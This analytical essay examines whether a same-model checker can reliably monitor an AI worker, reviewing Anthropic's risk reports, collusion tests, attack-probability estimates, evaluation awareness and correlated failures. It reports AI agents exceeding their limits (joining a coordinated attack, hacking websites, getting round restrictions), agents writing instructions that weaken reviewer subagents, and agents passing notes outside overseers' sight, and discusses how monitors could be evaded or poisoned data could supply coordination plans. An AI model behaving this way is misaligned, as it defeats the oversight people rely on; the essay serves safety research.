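Whether the checker in the coding system can safely run on the worker's model depends on whether the two copies fail independently. Anthropic mentions this condition in half a sentence and doesn't explain how to tell whether two copies meet it. Tests for collusion can't show that they do, because a common cause can make copies fail together even when they aren't colluding.

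Research on errors gives some support for independence between copies. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of advanced reasoning models into a systematic part and a random part. As tasks got harder and the models reasoned for longer, the random part increasingly dominated. Random errors should differ between copies, so a second copy would catch many of them. But a decision to break the rules differs from an error on a hard problem, and hundreds of agents on OpenAI's message board made that decision together.

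Anthropic also relies on independence when it estimates whether it would catch Mythos Preview misbehaving. For the most common risks, it assumes that the model decides roughly independently, at each good opportunity, whether to attack. With *n* opportunities and a probability *p* of attacking at each, the chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. Even then, the chance that the model never attacks or attacks at least twice is

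1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹,

which approaches 63% as *n* grows. Anthropic concludes that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would give its monitors several chances to notice.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the 63%, because more than half of that figure comes from cases in which the model never attacks. With 100 opportunities and a 1% chance of attacking at each, the model never attacks 37% of the time, attacks once 37% of the time, and attacks more than once 26% of the time. If it attacks at all, it has a 58% chance of attacking only once. Repeated attacks become more likely than a single attack only if the model averages about 1.3 attacks or more. Anthropic may still be right, since it also doubts that Mythos Preview could keep its attack rate that low, but that argument depends on the model's lack of skill.

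If a shared trigger made the model attack at many opportunities at once, a lone attack would be unlikely and Anthropic would probably notice something. But Anthropic might not notice until all the attacks were under way, whereas independent attacks would usually be spread out enough for the first to serve as a warning.

### How strong the evidence against collusion is

The February and April reports give the same two main pieces of evidence that Claude models don't cover for each other. The first is manual review. In the most important settings, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that other Claude models had scored. They picked a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on the scores. They saw no sign of deliberate tampering and didn't find "many important" cases of bad behaviour that the scorers had missed.

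This is the better evidence of the two, because people read the transcripts. It can rule out frequent tampering but not rare tampering. For example, if the researchers read for 30 hours at five minutes a transcript, and a third of the transcripts they read were chosen at random, they would have read 120 random transcripts. Finding no tampering in those 120 would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 2.5%. The real limit would be higher, because only transcripts containing bad behaviour to hide can provide evidence about tampering. The review was also uneven, as Anthropic read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

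For the second piece of evidence, Anthropic had a model monitor another instance of itself and gave it a reason to overlook that instance's bad behaviour. Anthropic observed nothing concerning, but it describes the samples as small and the model-written scenarios as probably not very realistic. Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in the February tests and Opus 4.6 did most of it in the April ones, so one Claude model was judging whether another had covered for its own copy. If Claude models share a tendency to be lenient, it could have affected both the monitor and the grader.

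The small samples may be the least serious of these problems. Thirteen realistic tests with no collusion would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of collusion is below the 22% at which a same-model checker stops being the better choice. But the checker's value depends on the chance of collusion when the worker is already hostile, and Anthropic tested Mythos Preview as it is, with another instance's bad behaviour staged. If the model has no hostile goal, it will report its copy every time, and the test won't show what two copies with a hostile goal would do. The result is evidence that Mythos Preview isn't coherently misaligned, but only weak evidence about how far to trust a same-model checker if it is.

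The model may also have recognised the test. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed and suspected there was more. METR recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. Its criticism applies especially to a honeypot, because a hostile monitor that recognised the test would have good reason to report its copy.

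In the April report, Anthropic responds to concerns about evaluation awareness mainly with evidence from real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. It also suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested and found only limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Neither response gives much reassurance about the tests involving the model's own copies, which were small and artificial.

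The February report adds a test of whether models favour their own work, in which Anthropic told three Claude models that they were grading their own outputs. Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself modestly when quality was a matter of judgement, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed almost no favouritism. As Anthropic acknowledges, this is less direct evidence, since a model could grade its own essays fairly and still protect a copy that shared its goal.

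None of these tests covers a checker that has been given bad instructions by another agent. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs that launch their own reviewer subagents sometimes give them instructions that lead to much less critical reviews. The essay tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to play down problems. Bad instructions can therefore weaken an honest checker even when the agent that wrote them isn't hostile.

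### Why the rating rose in August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic consistently rated the risk as very low:

| Document | Rating |
|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4, October 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Report on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Mythos 5 system card, as corrected in June 2026 | Very low |
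| Company-wide risk report, August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an earlier company-wide report from February, gives sabotage the same rating as the Opus 4.6 report does. The rating labels are close together. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card said "low" where the main text said "very low", until Anthropic corrected the summary in June. The ratings also don't correspond to stated probabilities. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise estimate.

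Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of those arguments.

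Anthropic investigated the incidents and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The incidents did not reveal a shared hidden plan. Anthropic considered them more serious than the similar behaviour in its system cards. It reports milder behaviour in Opus 5, which tried to get round restrictions or use services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (fewer than 100 per million), and did so to finish the user's task.

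These findings are evidence against coherent misalignment, but they are also a reason to doubt that copies of a model make errors independently. If separate instances misread the same kind of evidence in separate incidents, a second copy checking the first might well misread it too.

In the August report, Anthropic divided the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. For each part, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the expected harm, times the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, and Anthropic now treats this as separate from whether the model pursues a consistent goal. This improves on the April definitions, because a model could be reckless in every context without having a plan. The single-adversary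 assumption requires misalignment that is both pervasive and directed at a goal.

Anthropic considered severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also expected context-dependent misalignment to cause little harm, but was less confident about this. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz found the arguments for expecting little harm weak and based mostly on Anthropic's experience so far. Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since a model could be misaligned whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model would appear safe in every test and then behave much like a single adversary in most real work.

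Mowshowitz points out another inconsistency. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which a person or an AI causes on purpose, as low. The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so the total could not have been very low in any case.

Engineered misalignment is also the most plausible way for copies to become a true single adversary. Anthropic noted in April that someone who poisoned the training data could include detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate. Hostile copies would then have a common plan from the start. However, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a competent attacker or an earlier Claude model would try to supply the information most useful for getting past its monitoring.

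### Anderson's objection about correlated failures

Anderson calls the August report generally thoughtful and its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable. Anderson's objection, published later that month, is that Anthropic underestimates very widespread correlated failures where they would matter most. Anderson considers these failures less dangerous than a coordinated scheme but thinks developers and outside evaluators still give them too little weight. In the worst case, a shared trigger would cause a "sudden turn" by agents throughout a company. Anderson expects many of the report's arguments to stop holding as models become more capable, especially if developers train them more in groups.

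Anthropic's April report, published four months before the objection, partly answers it. Anthropic acknowledged that context-dependent misalignment could produce coordinated harm if the same triggers were reliably present in many similar contexts, but thought this was unlikely to go unnoticed for two reasons. A harmful idea or complex plan that spread to hundreds of instances over a few days would have to pass through text that people or monitors read. Real work inside the company before release would also probably reveal any misalignment that such work could trigger.

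The argument about spread is persuasive when agents have to pass a long message to each other. It is less persuasive for Anderson's example of a trigger in a company's shared code, because thousands of agents could read the same file without sending each other anything. Trial use would probably expose a trigger that was already in the code, but not one that somebody added later. Anthropic concedes much of this when it says the remaining risk comes from changes in how it uses its models, such as a new tool that brings out behaviour nobody has seen before. If the company gave that tool to all its agents on the same day, the tool would be the kind of common cause that worries Anderson.

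Whether people would notice in time is also uncertain. On OpenAI's message board, most of the agents joined the attack within a day. But according to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those evaluations, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring would have failed. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Most evaluations fell outside the automated monitoring that Anthropic described in April, so the problem was a gap in coverage, not a monitor protecting another model.

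The April report also mentions that agents could pass plans to each other over the open internet, where Anthropic has less oversight. Anthropic rated this risk as low partly because few people had access to Mythos Preview. Agents running on its successor, Mythos 5, later passed notes to each other this way in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

Anthropic already follows part of Anderson's advice about monitors, since a different model, Opus 4.6, did most of the automated monitoring of Mythos Preview. Anderson recommends a monitor from a different model family because a trigger that worked on Claude models in general could affect both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while one that worked only on Mythos Preview would not affect the monitor.
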